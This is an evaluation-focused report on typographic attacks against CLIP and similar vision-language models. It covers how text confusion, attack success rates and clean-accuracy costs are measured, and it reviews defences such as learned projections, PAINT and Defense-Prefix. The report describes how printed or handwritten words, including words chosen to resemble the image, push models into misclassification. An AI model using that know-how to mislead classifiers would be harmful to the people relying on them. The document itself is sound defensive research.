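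The formula uses the undefended model's clean accuracy so that a defence gets no credit for doing worse on clean images. In the invented test where clean accuracy falls from 80% to 78% and attacked accuracy rises from 45% to 65%, the defence recovers 20 of the 35 points lost, or 57%. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrinks by more, from 35 points to 13, or 63%, because 2 points of that reduction come from the drop in clean accuracy.

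The share of lost accuracy that is recovered is too unstable to be useful for models that lose little. GPT-4o lost only 2.67 points to the handwritten notes in *SCAM*, so regaining one point would count as recovering 37% of the loss. The share also leaves out any accuracy lost on clean images.

### The list of candidate labels

Changing the list of candidate labels can change the classifier's prediction even if the image and model stay the same. Suppose a photograph shows a husky next to a note that reads "kettle", and the image vector has a similarity of 0.26 with "wolf", 0.25 with "kettle", 0.24 with "husky" and 0.20 with "cat". A classifier that picks the most similar label would predict "wolf" from the full list, but "kettle" if "wolf" were removed.

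| Candidate labels | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| husky, wolf, kettle, cat | wolf | other error |
| husky, kettle | kettle | text confusion |
| husky, wolf, cat | wolf | other error |
| husky, cat | husky | correct |

The model has the same weakness in all four rows. With the full list, its preference for "kettle" over "husky" does not show, because "wolf" scores higher than both. In the last two rows, the written word is not on the list, so the model cannot choose it and a TCR of 0% would be meaningless.

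In the ImageNet experiments of Materzyńska and colleagues, the random strings added to the images were seldom class names, so nearly all the additional errors could not be predictions of the written label. The experiments therefore show that added text increases errors, but not whether the model would have predicted the written label instead of the object's class if the text had named a class.

With only two candidates, the object and the written word, every wrong answer is text confusion. The other-error rate is zero and TCR equals 100% minus OCA, so reporting TCR alongside OCA adds no information. *SCAM* uses this design. Its ViT-B/16 model named the object on 69.16% of the attacked photographs and therefore the written word on the other 30.84%. What appears to be the same model had almost the same TCR on RTA-100, 30.8%, but an accuracy of only 56.3%, because 12.9% of its answers were other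 errors. The two tests use different photographs, so the match in TCR may be a coincidence. But the example shows that accuracy can differ by almost 13 points between tests with nearly the same TCR.

Short lists of candidate labels can also hide damage to object recognition, so a long list is better for judging a defence, provided it includes the written words.

Long lists of answer options are harder to use with large vision-language models. Wang and colleagues wanted to count every kind of misclassification, but InstructBLIP, the model of this type that they tested, did not handle many options well. An open question would have required them to match free-form answers to class names, which can introduce further errors. They therefore used two options and did not measure other errors. Even with two options, these models can still give an invalid answer, though in *SCAM* fewer than 1% of their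 answers did not follow the required format.

### Attack success rates and their denominators

Studies that focus on attacks often report an attack success rate instead of accuracy. Wang and colleagues distinguish *untargeted* attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from *targeted* attacks, which succeed only if the model names the written class. They prefer the untargeted rate because any mistake can be harmful, such as confusing one road sign with another.

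The choice of denominator can affect either rate as much as the choice of model does. The rate can cover all images or only those that the model classifies correctly without the text. Goh and colleagues instead left out only images that the model had already assigned to the target class.

For an example, take the undefended model in the invented test, which classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly without text and 450 with it. Suppose the individual results are as follows:

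| | Object named with text | Written word named | Third class named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without text | 440 | 280 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong without text | 10 | 20 | 170 | 200 |
| All images | 450 | 300 | 250 | 1,000 |

The same results then give four different success rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success, all images | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Untargeted success, first correct only | 360 / 800 | 45% |
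| Targeted success, all images | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Targeted success, first correct only | 280 / 800 | 35% |

Over all images, the untargeted rate is 100% minus attacked accuracy, and the targeted rate is the TCR. Counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack lowers the untargeted rate here but raises the targeted rate.

In their main experiments on CLIP, Wang and colleagues used only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which left 30,940 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They note that this is the convention in research on adversarial images, since it counts only mistakes that the attack causes. The convention works well for comparing attacks on one model, but it is risky for comparing a model with its defended version, because each version has its own set of images that it classifies correctly before the attack.

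Suppose a defence only makes the model worse. Adding text turns the undefended model's right answer into a wrong one on 360 photographs, and the defended model misclassifies 100 of these even without text. All other predictions stay the same. Attacked accuracy is still 45%, but the untargeted success rate falls from 45% (360 of 800) to 37% (260 of 700), and the accuracy drop (clean minus attacked accuracy) shrinks from 35 points to 25. Both measures make the worse model look more robust, although it classifies no additional images correctly. Testing both models on the images that the undefended model classifies correctly without text would avoid this.

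Including all images has the opposite problem, because it credits the attack with mistakes that the model was making anyway. This happened when Wang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP. They printed a word in the white space at the top of each image and asked the model to choose between the true label and that word:

| Choice of word | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Reported targeted success |
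|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62% | 49% | 51% |
| Similar to the image | 63% | 39% | 61% |

The reported success rates are 100% minus accuracy with text. The model misclassified 38% of the images before any word was added, so the 51% success rate for random words corresponds to a drop in accuracy of only 13 points. These figures imply that random words caused the model to misclassify at least 21% of the images it had first classified correctly, and similar words at least 38%. The exact shares depend on how many answers changed from wrong to right, which cannot be calculated from the averages.

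The choice of words also affects the split between text confusion and other errors. Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP with 579 one-word class names, each written eight times on the image. Some words had a targeted success rate below 5%, others above 20%. When they paired each image with a word that CLIP already rated as similar to it, attacks succeeded more often and a larger share of the errors went to the written class. A test set with randomly chosen words may therefore give a lower TCR than one made by an attacker who knows the model.

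### Probabilities of the object and the word

All the measures so far depend only on the model's top answer, so they count a narrow win for the written word the same as a clear one. Hufe and colleagues report attacked accuracy but no TCR. To show that certain attention heads carry the influence of the text, they tracked the probabilities of the object and the written word while gradually changing how much those heads draw on the image. In one example, with "firearm" as the object and "banana" as the written word, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4% and that of "banana" fell from 96.8% to 24.6%.

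Probabilities can reveal a partial effect that accuracy misses. If a defence had lowered the probability of "banana" only from 96.8% to 55%, the prediction would still be wrong, but a slightly stronger version might correct it. An average over many images is harder to interpret, because an average of 50% for the written word could mean that the model assigns the word about 50% on every image, or that it assigns nearly 100% to the word on half of them and nearly 100% to the object on the rest.

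Unlike accuracy, probabilities also depend on the temperature. The two values in the firearm example add up to 100%, so apparently these were the only two labels. If the temperature was 0.01, the cosine similarity for "banana" started about 0.034 above that for "firearm" and ended about 0.011 below it. At a temperature of 0.07, the same change in the image vector would have raised the probability of "firearm" from 38% to 54%. Average probabilities from models with different temperatures or different lists of labels are therefore not comparable, even on the same test images.

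## Measuring the cost on ordinary images

Papers on defences against misleading text often report that the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. When the drop is this small, the choice of baseline or test set can change the result as much as the defence does.

### What a report of clean cost should contain

The undefended and the defended model must classify the same images, with the same class descriptions, candidate labels, resizing and cropping, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the defence. Dyslexify, the defence of Hufe and colleagues, switches off attention heads that respond to text. Over five CLIP models, average accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 81.23% without it and 81.04% with it, a drop of 0.19 points (averages calculated from their results). Liu and colleagues reprint the defended average but subtract it from their own undefended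 average of 81.5%, which gives a drop of 0.5 points. They note that the protocols differ and leave these figures out of their rankings, but anyone who copies the 0.5 figure will report more than twice the drop measured in the original test.

Measuring clean accuracy requires several datasets, including some unlike the data used to build the defence. Dyslexify stops adding heads to its list when accuracy on the ImageNet-100 training images would fall by a full point, so a loss of less than a point on the test images mostly confirms that the stopping rule works. ViT-L lost 0.24 points on those test images, but 1.17 on photographs of food and 1.74 on photographs of aircraft. The contrast was sharper when Hufe and colleagues trained Azuma and Matsui's defence on ImageNet-100 with printed words. Clean accuracy rose by 1.94 points on ImageNet-100 but fell by 3.42 on aircraft, so testing on ImageNet-100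 alone would have made the defence appear to improve the model.

A mean over datasets should appear with the individual results. On four sets of skin-lesion photographs, Dyslexify changed clean accuracy by −0.33, +0.30, +0.50 and +4.54 points. The mean gain is 1.25 points, but it falls to 0.16 without the last dataset.

Within a single dataset, overall accuracy can also hide losses in rare classes, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They suggest requiring a defence to preserve accuracy on each class separately. If a test has 100 equally common classes and a defence loses 30 points on one of them, overall accuracy falls by just 0.3 points. For defences against text, the classes to check first are those that people recognise partly by their writing, such as book covers.

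Many defences also have an adjustable strength, such as the number of heads to switch off. One pair of clean and attacked accuracies describes only one setting, so one defence may look better than another only because its designers chose a different compromise. Plotting clean accuracy against attacked accuracy for every setting lets readers compare defences at the same drop in clean accuracy. Hufe and colleagues plot both accuracies as the number of disabled heads grows. Liu and colleagues varied how much the selected heads use the image, in five steps from normal use to none. Attacked accuracy rose with each step while clean accuracy hardly moved, which is a good reason to choose the strongest setting.

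Such a plot usually marks the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on one accuracy without losing on the other. In the plot by Liu and colleagues, seven of the eight points on the frontier are versions of their own defence, partly because they included several versions, which gave it more chances to reach the frontier.

### Overall accuracy and the break-even rate

To weigh a clean cost against a robustness gain, one needs the attack rate *p*, the share of images in use that carry a text distractor. The accuracy over all images in use is then

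overall accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × attacked accuracy

Adding a defence changes the first part by −(1 − p) × clean cost and the second by +p × robustness gain. Overall accuracy rises if

p × robustness gain > (1 − p) × clean cost

Solving for p gives the rate above which the defence pays off:

break-even attack rate = clean cost / (clean cost + robustness gain)

Suppose that a defence lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 79% and raises attacked accuracy from 50% to 70%. The clean cost is 1 point and the robustness gain is 20, so the break-even rate is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The overall accuracies in this invented case are:

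| Attack rate | Undefended | Defended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.00% | 79.00% | −1.00 |
| 1% | 79.70% | 78.91% | −0.79 |
| 5% | 78.50% | 78.55% | +0.05 |
| 10% | 77.00% | 78.10% | +1.10 |
| 20% | 74.00% | 77.20% | +3.20 |

When the drop in clean accuracy is small, the break-even rate is close to the drop divided by the gain, so a percentage error in measuring the drop causes nearly the same percentage error in the rate. If the drop were 0.5 points instead of 1, the rate would be 2.4%, and at 1.5 points it would be 7.0%. If clean accuracy does not drop and the gain is positive, the defence helps at any attack rate above zero.

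The calculation assumes that both accuracies come from images like those the system will receive, with the same candidate labels. Results for two versions of the defence by Liu and colleagues show how much this matters. One version suppresses the selected heads on every image. The other suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with that on ordinary images. The always-on version is 0.9 points less accurate on clean images but more accurate on attacked ones. The formula uses these two differences to give the attack rate above which the always-on version is the better choice. On the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, its advantage under attack is 5.6 points, and the rate is about 14%. On IN-100-Text, which uses signs and watermarks, the advantage is only 0.5 points, and the rate is about 64%. Both rates are this report's own calculations from rounded averages,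 and the photographs have no matched clean set. Someone choosing between the two versions would need to know what kind of text to expect as well as how often it will appear.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked image does *k* times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the break-even rate becomes

clean cost / (clean cost + k × robustness gain)

With k = 10, the rate in the invented case falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. A clinic might accept this weighting if the attack makes a model classify melanomas as benign. The opposite weighting might be appropriate if the ordinary images are medical and the attacked ones are mostly pranks.

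The attack rate is hard to know. Yang and colleagues expect practical systems to receive mostly natural images and face few adversaries, and warn that designers may then prefer a more accurate model without protection. Attackers can also change the rate, perhaps because the system has become a more attractive target. Accidental distractors are more predictable, but ordinary test images already contain some of them, so clean accuracy includes their effect and *p* should count only additional misleading text. Since users will seldom know their rate precisely, a paper can at least publish the break-even rate and let them judge whether theirs is likely to be higher.

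### Text that helps and text that misleads

A defence that makes a model ignore text removes some information useful for classifying ordinary images. For example, the name on a packet of rice helps distinguish it from a packet of sugar, but a photographer's watermark on the same picture is irrelevant at best and may shift the prediction towards a wrong class.

In an invented example, two shops each test a classifier on 1,000 ordinary photographs. A model that ignores text is right on 80% of images of every kind. A model that uses text is right on 80% of images without relevant text, 95% of those with helpful text and 40% of those with misleading text.

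| Kind of image | Shop A: images | Using text | Ignoring text | Shop B: images | Using text | Ignoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant text | 850 | 680 | 680 | 850 | 680 | 680 |
| Helpful text | 100 | 95 | 80 | 120 | 114 | 96 |
| Misleading text | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| All, correct | 1,000 | 795 | 800 | 1,000 | 806 | 800 |

Ignoring text raises clean accuracy by 0.5 points in shop A and lowers it by 0.6 points in shop B, although the models are the same. At these rates, the gains and losses cancel with about 2.7 images with helpful text for each one with misleading text. A near-zero change in clean accuracy can therefore mean that text hardly matters on the test images, or that large gains and losses offset each other. In the second case, the result could be quite different on another dataset.

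### Writing in ImageNet and in CLIP's training images

The best-documented text cue in ImageNet is a watermark on images of the class "carton", meaning a cardboard box. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training images of this class have the watermark across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there in Chinese characters. None of the validation images of cartons has it. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

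Li and colleagues tested whether models use the watermark by laying a transparent one, with different Chinese words, over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Three CLIP models used zero-shot lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the CLIP gain on cartons is only six to eight photographs. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web on which many CLIP models are trained, which may explain how these models learned to use the watermark.

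However, most of CLIP's overall loss of accuracy has some other cause. The probability that these CLIP models gave to "carton", averaged over all images, rose by at most 0.03 points. Almost any added text may lower CLIP's accuracy, since random words that seldom named a class also did so.

The carton case also shows that whether a text cue appears useful can depend on the test images. A defence that removes the cue would not lower accuracy on the validation cartons, because none of them has the watermark. On photographs like those in the training set, the same defence might lower accuracy on cartons but raise it on other watermarked images.

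Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other classes sensitive to text. They printed strings of seven random symbols on 998 ImageNet images and measured how well each class score separated the marked images from the originals, for 20 models trained on ImageNet. The classes sensitive to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with writing. Those sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits were classes such as "web site" and "book jacket". Lettering helps make a book jacket recognisable, so a defence that suppresses every response to letters may well lower accuracy on that class.

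Text is common in CLIP's training data. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text detector on almost two billion images from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the images with text, at least one detected word also appeared in the caption. *Less is More* (2023) reports a lower share, about 40%, for a different training set of 1.1 billion pairs.

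Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images and measured CLIP's similarity score again to see how much the text contributes to the match between image and caption. The average score for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of the same shape taken from other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the text. For some images, though, the score rose without the text, so the text had been a distractor.

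These figures probably overstate how much text helps on ordinary images. LAION's creators filtered the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, which seems to give higher scores to pictures that contain words from their own captions. Higher similarity to a caption also doesn't necessarily mean a correct classification. If a holiday photograph and its caption both contain the name of a travel agency, reading the name improves the match but doesn't help to identify the beach in the picture.

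The most direct evidence for classification comes from Hufe and colleagues, who blurred all detected text in ordinary ImageNet-100 images and left the models unchanged. Accuracy changed by between −0.28 and +0.14 points across five CLIP models, so text has almost no net effect on accuracy on these images. It may still matter for individual images, because the averages do not show how many predictions changed in each direction, and the detector may have missed some text.

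Many images contain text. Liu and colleagues found that the most text-sensitive units in their analysis of CLIP respond to product labels, book titles, engraved plaques and watermarks in ordinary photographs. Hufe and colleagues found that the head in ViT-B with the highest score on their measure of attention to text reacts to copyright tags in ImageNet-100. Switching off this head therefore changes how the model processes some ordinary photographs as well as attacked ones.

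### Damage to object recognition

A defence can lower clean accuracy even on images without text, because the components or weights it alters may also help to recognise objects. Blurring the text and switching off heads separately, and then together, makes it possible to look for this kind of damage. If a model loses accuracy only because it no longer uses text, switching off the heads should cost nothing extra once the text is blurred. The changes in clean accuracy below, in percentage points, are calculated from the accuracies that Hufe and colleagues report for ImageNet-100:

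| Model | Blurring the text | Switching off heads, text visible | Switching off heads, text already blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −0.04 | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| ViT-L | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| ViT-H | +0.14 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| ViT-g | −0.04 | −0.66 | −0.68 |
| ViT-bigG | −0.12 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

In the three largest models, switching off the heads lowers accuracy as much when the text is blurred as when it is visible, so the loss seems to come from damage to object recognition. ViT-L fits the other explanation, that the model loses useful information from the text. Blurring the text and switching off the heads lower its accuracy by about the same amount, and doing both lowers it no further. ViT-B improves without the heads even when the text is blurred, so the improvement cannot come only from ignoring misleading words. All these differences are small. If the test set has 5,000 images,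 0.34 points is 17 photographs, so the pattern is only tentative.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how the damage could arise. They ranked attention heads by their response to words printed in a border beside the image, then tested how well the ranking predicted which heads restored accuracy under attack when suppressed individually. In ViT-H/14, borders without text produced a much less predictive ranking than borders with text, but in ViT-B/16, plain and blank borders worked almost as well as real words. The "text" heads in ViT-B/16 therefore seem to respond to borders in general, and some may have functions unrelated to reading.

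Bykov and colleagues took DenseNet-161, a network trained on ImageNet, removed the features in its last hidden layer that responded most to Chinese watermarks, and trained a new output layer for a different dataset. Removing 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to watermarks, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. But training a new output layer may have let the classifier use other features to make up for the missing ones, so the result may not carry over to a defence that switches off parts of CLIP without retraining.

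### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

An older dispute over whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy concerns a different kind of attack, which changes many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between their accuracy and the size of the change needed to fool them. The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the model on the result.

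Clean losses from these defences are often much larger than those reported for defences against text. In tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.81% to 83.51% and raised attacked accuracy from 0% to 43.51%, a break-even rate of about 19%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the clean loss was 3.1 points and the break-even rate about 4%. Dyslexify lowered ViT-g's accuracy by 0.66 points on ImageNet-100 and raised it by 22.06 points on the same dataset with printed words, a break-even rate of about 3%. All three break-even rates were calculated for this report. One likely reason for the large losses is that adversarial training has to protect against every possible small change anywhere in the image, while misleading text takes a more recognisable form.

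Strengthening a defence can also lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a defence designed to trade accuracy for robustness. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the simplified ImageNet, tripling the weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 2.4. Then doubling the increased weight lowered both.

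Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss may be inevitable, and proved it for an artificial task. The classifier has to tell apart two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, from two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. A small change cannot flip it.
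- A large number *d* of weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is a tiny amount η above zero for class +1 and η below zero for class −1.

Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but averaging them cancels most of the randomness. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average reverses, and a classifier that depends on it is right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

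No classifier can combine the two advantages. Out of 100 ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong in 5. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most one error, so it must follow the weak features in at least 4 of these 5 conflicts. The attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95 cases by reversing the weak features. A classifier that follows them four times out of five is then right in only a fifth of the 95 cases, which is 19. It also loses the original 5, because all the features now point to the wrong class. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *q* and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, attacked accuracy is at most

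δ × q / (1 − q)

For q = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data does not raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images from different classes are well separated. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in standard experiments change each value by at most 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also well separated, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images.

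If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. The two classes in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because their random features overlap.

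This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the losses on current training methods, and they have some evidence. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model correctly classified 99.84% of its training images but only 83.51% of new ones. Dropout, a standard technique against such overfitting, raised both the clean and the attacked accuracy of TRADES on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Its clean accuracy was still below that of an undefended model.

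Yang and colleagues' guarantee does not directly cover misleading text, because a black pen stroke on a white tag can change a colour value by almost 1, far more than the distances they measured. But the same reasoning works for changes of text instead of small pixel changes. Suppose an attacker adds words to photographs of dogs and photographs of mice. As long as the animal stays visible, no altered picture could have come from both groups, so a classifier could in principle be right on all of them.

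When classes differ only in their text, no defence can make a classifier robust to changed text without losing accuracy on ordinary images. If two flavours of yoghurt come in pots that are identical except for the name, changing the name on one makes its picture indistinguishable from an ordinary picture of the other. Any answer the classifier gives will be wrong for either the altered pot or the genuine one.

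The argument of Tsipras and colleagues applies to cases in between, where the object's appearance is the strong feature and the text is the feature an attacker can reverse. Suppose two brands of rice look different enough to identify 95% of packets without reading, and the printed name settles the rest. If an attacker can forge the name perfectly, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be right on at most 19% of the forged packets. But a sticky note is an imperfect forgery, so a classifier could in principle ignore handwriting stuck on a packet and still use the printed name.

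Neither argument implies that a classifier must lose clean accuracy on ordinary object classes, though it still can in practice. Tsipras and colleagues note that even where a perfect classifier exists, models may depend on features that can be manipulated, and then lose accuracy when robust training removes those features. On ImageNet-100, however, blurring the text hardly affected CLIP's accuracy, and the three largest models lost as much accuracy from Dyslexify with the text blurred as with it visible. Those losses seem to come more from a shortcoming of the method, as Yang and colleagues would expect, than from ignoring useful text.

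## Defences that learn a projection, new weights or a prompt token

A trained defence adapts a finished CLIP model using images with misleading text. Training only for correct answers on those images could badly damage the recognition of ordinary ones, so each method also includes something meant to limit the damage. Materzyńska and colleagues train a matrix that discards part of CLIP's vectors. Ilharco and colleagues retrain the image encoder and then mix the new weights with the old ones. Azuma and Matsui train a single artificial word for the prompt. The three methods date from 2022 and 2023, and their designers tested them mainly on OpenAI's original CLIP models.

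### A projection that discards spelling

ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that Materzyńska and colleagues used, turns each image or text into 512 numbers. Some directions in this 512-dimensional space may mostly record the spelling of a word, and others the look of an object. If so, a classifier could resist misleading words by leaving out the spelling directions. Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of 512:

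| | Looks like a dog | Looks like a mouse | Contains the letters "mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog with a "mouse" tag | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Description "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Description "mouse" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "dog" and 0.64 with "mouse", so the classifier predicts "mouse". Without the third number, the similarities are 1 and 0, and the prediction is "dog".

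CLIP's real vectors have no labelled columns, so Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W to find the directions worth keeping. W turns 512 numbers into 256, and the classifier compares the shortened image and text vectors. For each ImageNet photograph, they took its class description, a random string of letters (a real word half of the time), a picture of that string on a white background, and a copy of the photograph with the string printed on it. The training makes some pairs of these more similar and others less similar:

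L = (L₁ + L₂ + L₆) − (L₃ + L₄ + L₅) + γ × ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Each numbered term is a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP, and is low if the two members of a pair match. L₁, L₂ and L₆ cover pairs that show the same object, such as a photograph with and without the string, while L₃, L₄ and L₅ cover pairs that share only the string.

The last term, with γ = 0.5, protects clean accuracy. I is the identity matrix, and the term is zero if the rows of W are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Such a matrix drops some directions but does not stretch or squeeze the rest, so most of what CLIP has learned about objects should survive. The results on ImageNet show how much depends on it:

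| Version | Ordinary images | Images with printed text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without the projection | 56.72% | 33.04% |
| Projection, γ = 0 | 12.89% | 9.40% |
| Projection, γ = 0.5 (final version) | 50.37% | 40.62% |
| Projection, γ = 0.5, without L₃, L₄ and L₅ | 51.52% | 41.39% |

Even the final version loses 6.35 points on ordinary images to gain 7.58 on images with text, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of images contain text distractors (own calculation). The version in the last row does better on both kinds of image and would suit a designer who cared only about classification. Materzyńska and colleagues kept L₅ in the final version because their main aim was to separate reading from seeing, and L₅ made the projection much worse at matching pictures of words to their spelling.

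The number of dimensions also affects the trade-off. A 512 × 512 matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 only rotates the space, so every cosine similarity stays the same and the defence has no effect. A smaller matrix discards some directions, and some of those probably help to tell objects apart. Materzyńska and colleagues chose 256 dimensions because that size worked best for matching photographs with copies that had text added, which does not guarantee the best clean accuracy.

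Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on the paper's own photographs of objects with handwritten notes. The projection was trained only on printed text, so it evidently learned more than the appearance of one font.

### PAINT and the mixing coefficient

PAINT, short for "patching with interpolation", has two steps. Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tune (continue training) the image encoder on photographs from SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, with a wrong class name printed on each image. The text encoder stays frozen, so the model can still accept any list of classes.

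Fine-tuning tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses abilities that the new training does not exercise. The second step limits this by mixing the weights from before and after the fine-tuning:

θ_patched = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the weights of the image encoder, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, it becomes 0.235 at α = 0.35.

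In practice, blending the weights of two networks in different proportions often gives accurate networks if the two share part of their training. This wasn't obvious in advance, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so a blend of two good networks could be useless. With blending, one round of fine-tuning gives a whole curve of trade-offs. Ilharco and colleagues got similar trade-offs by stopping the fine-tuning early or by penalising large changes to the weights, but those methods need a new training run for each point on the curve.

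For misleading text, they published the curves only as graphs. They did tabulate the curves for several ordinary tasks, and these show the typical shape. Below are the results of fine-tuning ViT-B/32 to recognise car models, with ImageNet as the task whose accuracy they wanted to preserve:

| α | ImageNet | Car models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 63.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.10 | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 63.0% | 70.7% |
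| 0.50 | 62.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 55.2% | 79.2% |

Going halfway along the path gives 83% of the improvement on cars with 17% of the loss on ImageNet. The second half gains only 3.4 more points on cars and loses another 6.8 on ImageNet.

Ilharco and colleagues choose the α that maximises the average of the two accuracies on held-out images. On the full table for cars, which lists α in steps of 0.05, this rule gives α = 0.65 and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points (own calculation). For a defence, weighting the accuracies equally amounts to assuming that half of all images carry misleading text. If the car photographs stood in for attacked images and made up 5% of all images, overall accuracy would be highest at α = 0.15 or 0.20, where ImageNet accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points. A smaller α than the published rule gives therefore suits a user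 who expects few attacks.

Forgetting is less severe in larger models. Full fine-tuning on photographs of textures lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 51.3% for ViT-B/32, but only from 75.5% to 72.8% for the much larger ViT-L/14. Ilharco and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to patch against misleading text, although they were more vulnerable to it at first.

Their best-known result is a 41-point gain for ViT-L/14 on photographs of real notes. None of the objects or written words in those photographs was among the SUN397 classes. The loss on ImageNet was less than 1 point, so the break-even attack rate would be below 2.4%. That figure makes the trade-off look better than it is, because the model only had to choose between the object and the written word on the photographs, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

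### Defense-Prefix and its two losses

Azuma and Matsui add an artificial word, written [DP], before each class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP's text encoder turns every word into a vector before processing the sentence. Training changes only the vector for [DP] and leaves both encoders unchanged. All class names share the same [DP] vector.

In the invented example with three numbers, the description "mouse" resembles both a mouse and the written word. An ideal prefix would move it from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1, 0). The dog photograph would keep its similarity of 0.6 with "dog", and its similarity with "mouse" would fall to zero, although the image vector would still contain the spelling. Some visual evidence supports this account. When Azuma and Matsui used CLIP to steer an image generator, prompts such as "peas" and "corn" often produced pictures containing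 those words, while the same prompts with the prefix produced nonsense lettering.

The training data are pairs of images from ImageNet-100, one ordinary and one with a wrong class name printed on it. The *defence loss* applies to the attacked image. It is low if the model, using descriptions with the prefix, gives a high probability to the true class:

L_defence = −log p(true class | attacked image, descriptions with prefix)

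The *identity loss* applies to the ordinary image and protects clean accuracy. Let pᵢ be the probability of class *i* with the usual descriptions and qᵢ the probability with the prefix. Then

L_identity = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

L = L_defence + λ × L_identity

with λ = 3 in the published version. The identity loss, known in statistics as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the prefix leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose CLIP gives an ordinary photograph 70% for "dog" and 30% for "wolf". If the prefix changes this to 60% and 40%, the loss is only about 0.02, but if it swaps the two probabilities, the loss is about 0.34. The target is CLIP's original answer and not the true label, so the prefix has no incentive to correct CLIP's mistakes on ordinary images.

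Azuma and Matsui trained ViT-B/32 prefixes in several ways. Their averages cover ten ordinary datasets, the same ten with printed words, and three sets of photographs with handwritten notes:

| Version | Clean | Printed words | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without prefix | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Identity loss only | 61.72% | 35.19% | 51.16% |
| λ = 2.0 | 60.93% | 45.31% | 63.21% |
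| λ = 2.5 | 61.75% | 44.73% | 62.73% |
| λ = 3.0 (published version) | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |
| λ = 3.5 | 61.21% | 44.72% | 64.16% |
| λ = 4.0 | 61.37% | 44.82% | 64.71% |
| λ = 3.0, two artificial words | 59.57% | 43.41% | 60.41% |
| λ = 3.0, three artificial words | 47.3% | 34.23% | 48.07% |
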